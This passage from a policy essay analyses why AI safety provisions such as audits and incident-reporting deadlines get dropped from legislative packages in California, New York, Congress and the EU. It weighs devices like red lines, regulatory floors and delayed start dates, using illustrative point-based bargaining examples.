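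| FRONTIER Act: incident deadline | Shortened from 15 days to 72 hours | When the sponsors split up their June draft | Yes, and Congress has not voted |
| Council of Europe convention: duties on private companies | Each state may choose its own measures | Near the end of the drafting | No, but the United States could stay out |

Negotiators cut four of these ten terms late and narrowed a fifth. In each case, somebody who disliked the term could have blocked the deal or walked away from it. This pattern fits the erosion claim, but the rival explanation predicts it too. If a governor will veto a release ban, for example, the ban has an opponent who can block it, and it also lacks the votes.

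The cuts' late timing is also weak evidence that they were avoidable. Negotiators usually leave their hardest disagreements until the end, so late cuts would be common even if all of them were unavoidable. It is also easy to give a technical reason for a cut. Parliament said that two layers of rules for machinery duplicated each other, which is a reasonable argument and was also convenient for manufacturers.

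A better clue is whether the party that could block the deal asked for the cut. Governor Hochul insisted on removing the release ban from the RAISE Act, and the United States openly opposed a treaty that regulated companies, so the rival explanation seems right for both. The machinery case is less clear. Parliament had just refused an offer that left the machinery rules in place, but nobody knows whether it would have refused again as the August deadline got closer.

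The best evidence that safety terms erode is the removal of audit requirements. Legislators in both California and New York dropped them before the governor had to decide on the bill. Either governor's staff may have objected in private, but on the public record, legislators gave up the requirements without finding out whether they had to.

Two of the stronger terms should count for less as evidence of what survives when everyone wants a package to pass. One is outside evaluation in the EU code. The experts who drafted the code did not need anyone's vote, and companies could sign one chapter and refuse another, so the term never had to survive in an all-or-nothing package. The other is the shorter deadline for reporting incidents in the FRONTIER Act, which has not faced a vote. Tech Times reported that the June draft would have given developers 15 days to report an incident. The sponsors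 gave up little by shortening this in July, because the bill was still only a proposal.

The erosion claim fits the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models less well. Most of those duties survived opposition from France, Germany and Italy because Parliament could also block the law and refused to accept a code of conduct alone. Nobody with a comparable veto defended the audits in SB 53. The groups that wanted them could write letters, and most preferred a bill without audits to no bill. The evidence is therefore more consistent with a narrower claim than critics usually make: pressure to pass the package removes safety terms when their opponents can credibly walk away and their supporters can't.

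Even that conclusion is tentative, because the table covers only disputes that reporters and lawyers wrote about. It leaves out terms that a sponsor quietly dropped before publishing a first draft. If that happens often, the table understates how many safety terms are lost to the need to pass a package.

### What protects a term

Supporters can ask their principal to put a red line in the mandate, but this risks losing the whole package. In the worked example, suppose A's voters forbid any deal with audits below half strength. B would still gain a point from a half-strength deal and should accept it, so A gets 2.5 points where a more flexible negotiator might have ended up with 1. If the voters demand full-strength audits, B refuses and A gets nothing.

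A red line also restrains only the negotiator, and the principal can move it, as EU ambassadors did over machinery in the Omnibus talks. In the European Parliament, supporters of a safety term generally need to win in committee, before the talks begin. Micaela Del Monte reports in *Understanding trilogue* (2025) that members challenged 20 of the 187 committee mandates that Parliament used in first-reading talks between 2019 and 2024, and lost every time. Once negotiators reach a provisional deal, the committee votes on it as a whole.

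A better alternative to the deal protects safety terms more reliably than an instruction does, because it changes what the principal wants. Suppose that after an election, having no deal is worth 2 points to A, because friendlier state governments will pass audit laws anyway. A package without audits is worth only 1 point to A, so A now rejects it and will sign only if the audits have at least a third of their full strength. Something like this may have happened to the FRONTIER Act after the Democrats' victory in November. According to Lau and colleagues' summary, Politico reported that Lori Trahan's rewrite would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

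Supporters can keep a safety term out of trades by putting it in a stand-alone bill. Nobody can then swap it for research money, and legislators have to vote on it openly. But supporters lose the other provisions that might have won an opponent's vote. In the example, audits alone leave B 4 points worse off, so B would never agree to them.

The pieces of a divided package can also advance at different speeds. Saxena reports that after the sponsors split up the Great American AI Act, 11 bills carrying most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in another committee in mid-September. Recombining the pieces, as Obernolte suggested, would put the safety terms back in a larger bill that could carry them, but also expose them to all the trades that the split had avoided.

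A legislator who can't get annual audits might accept a weaker duty with a dated review, such as an audit every three years and a requirement that Congress revisit the question in 2029. But the review wouldn't require anyone to strengthen the duty. An expiry date is riskier still, because the duty ends if Congress does nothing.

Supporters could write the stronger duty into the law now but delay its start, so that it takes effect unless it is repealed. Suppose the points in the example are annual, and the law requires half-strength audits for three years and full-strength audits after that. B gains 1 point a year for three years, then loses 1 point a year indefinitely. B would probably agree only if B expected to get the later step repealed or to be gone by then.

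That expectation might well be correct. Colorado postponed its AI Act in 2025 and then replaced it before its main duties took effect. SB 53 lost its audit requirement even though the audits would not have begun until 2030.

Under floor preemption, stricter state laws survive, so a cut to the federal term does less damage. California or New York can still require what Congress left out. Common Dreams reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked for "strong, enforceable national protections as a regulatory floor" when Republicans tried to pass preemption through the defence bill. But a floor also makes the deal worth less to the side that wants preemption. In the example, suppose a floor reduces A's loss from preemption to nothing and B's gain from 4 points to 1. With child safety included, A gets 4 and B gets 0. B has no reason to sign, and even a weak audit would push B below 0.

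A federal floor protects the audits that states already require, but it leaves negotiators with little to offer in exchange for a federal audit requirement. Trahan's rewrite combines a floor with additional duties, so the industry's allies would have to make two concessions.

Supporters can't defend a safety term if they learn of its removal only after the deal. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, complains that the public sees the opening positions of Parliament and the Council and the final outcome, but gets only spoken updates from the lead negotiator in between. Publishing each draft would let outside groups object while the text can still change. It would also show every lobbyist which terms are weak, and negotiators might respond by moving their bargaining to phone calls.

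Publishing a draft law does little unless someone who reads it can act on it. California's constitution requires the legislature to post the final text of a bill for 72 hours before voting on it, so anyone could see that SB 53 no longer required audits, and the bill still passed. An earlier look at a draft might matter more in the EU, because Parliament and the Council can each reject the text.

None of these devices is likely to be enough to protect a term that no negotiator defends. A red line comes closest, provided the principal really would rather lose the package than the term. Floor preemption best limits the damage if the federal negotiations go badly, but it makes a federal deal harder to reach.

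### Half a term or none

Supporters of audits disagree about whether to accept half-strength audits when they can get them, partly because they disagree about the odds of getting full audits later. Suppose full audits are worth 10 points a year and half-strength audits 5, over the next ten years. Accepting half-strength audits now yields 50 points. Refusing them yields nothing for two years, then some chance of full audits for the remaining eight, which would be worth 80 points. Refusing makes sense only if that chance is above 62.5 percent.

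People who favour partial gains usually add that strengthening a weak law is easier than passing a new one. If accepting the half-strength version also brings a 30 percent chance that Congress raises it to full strength after two years, the value of accepting rises to 62 points. Supporters should then refuse only if they think their chance of getting everything later is above 77.5 percent.

Those who favour refusal reply that the half-strength deal may come with something harmful attached. Suppose the bill also preempts state laws worth 2 points a year, any later bill would do the same, and an upgrade is unlikely. The half-strength deal is then worth 3 points a year, or 30 over ten years. A full-strength deal two years later would be worth 8 points a year, or 64 over the remaining eight. Refusing now makes sense if the chance of getting that later deal is above about 47 percent. The two camps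 can therefore reasonably disagree even if they value audits equally, because one expects a weak law to be strengthened and the other expects the preemption to outlast the audits.

The events of 2026 gave both some support. The co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission rejected the June draft as a basis for talks, and five months later their party won both chambers and Trahan offered better terms. Refusing looks wise in hindsight, but the result depended on an election Democrats could have lost, and there is still no federal law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, took the opposite view in September. He told the conference that Saxena covered, "We need to get Jay's legislation done," meaning Obernolte's bills, and said that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. If he is right, there may be enough votes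 to pass audits, and their supporters should be slow to give them up.

Waiting two years is riskier if dangerous models are likely to arrive in that time, so someone who expects them soon should accept a weaker law than someone who doesn't. A legislator who can try again loses less by waiting. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia plans to bring his Utah bill back in the coming session.
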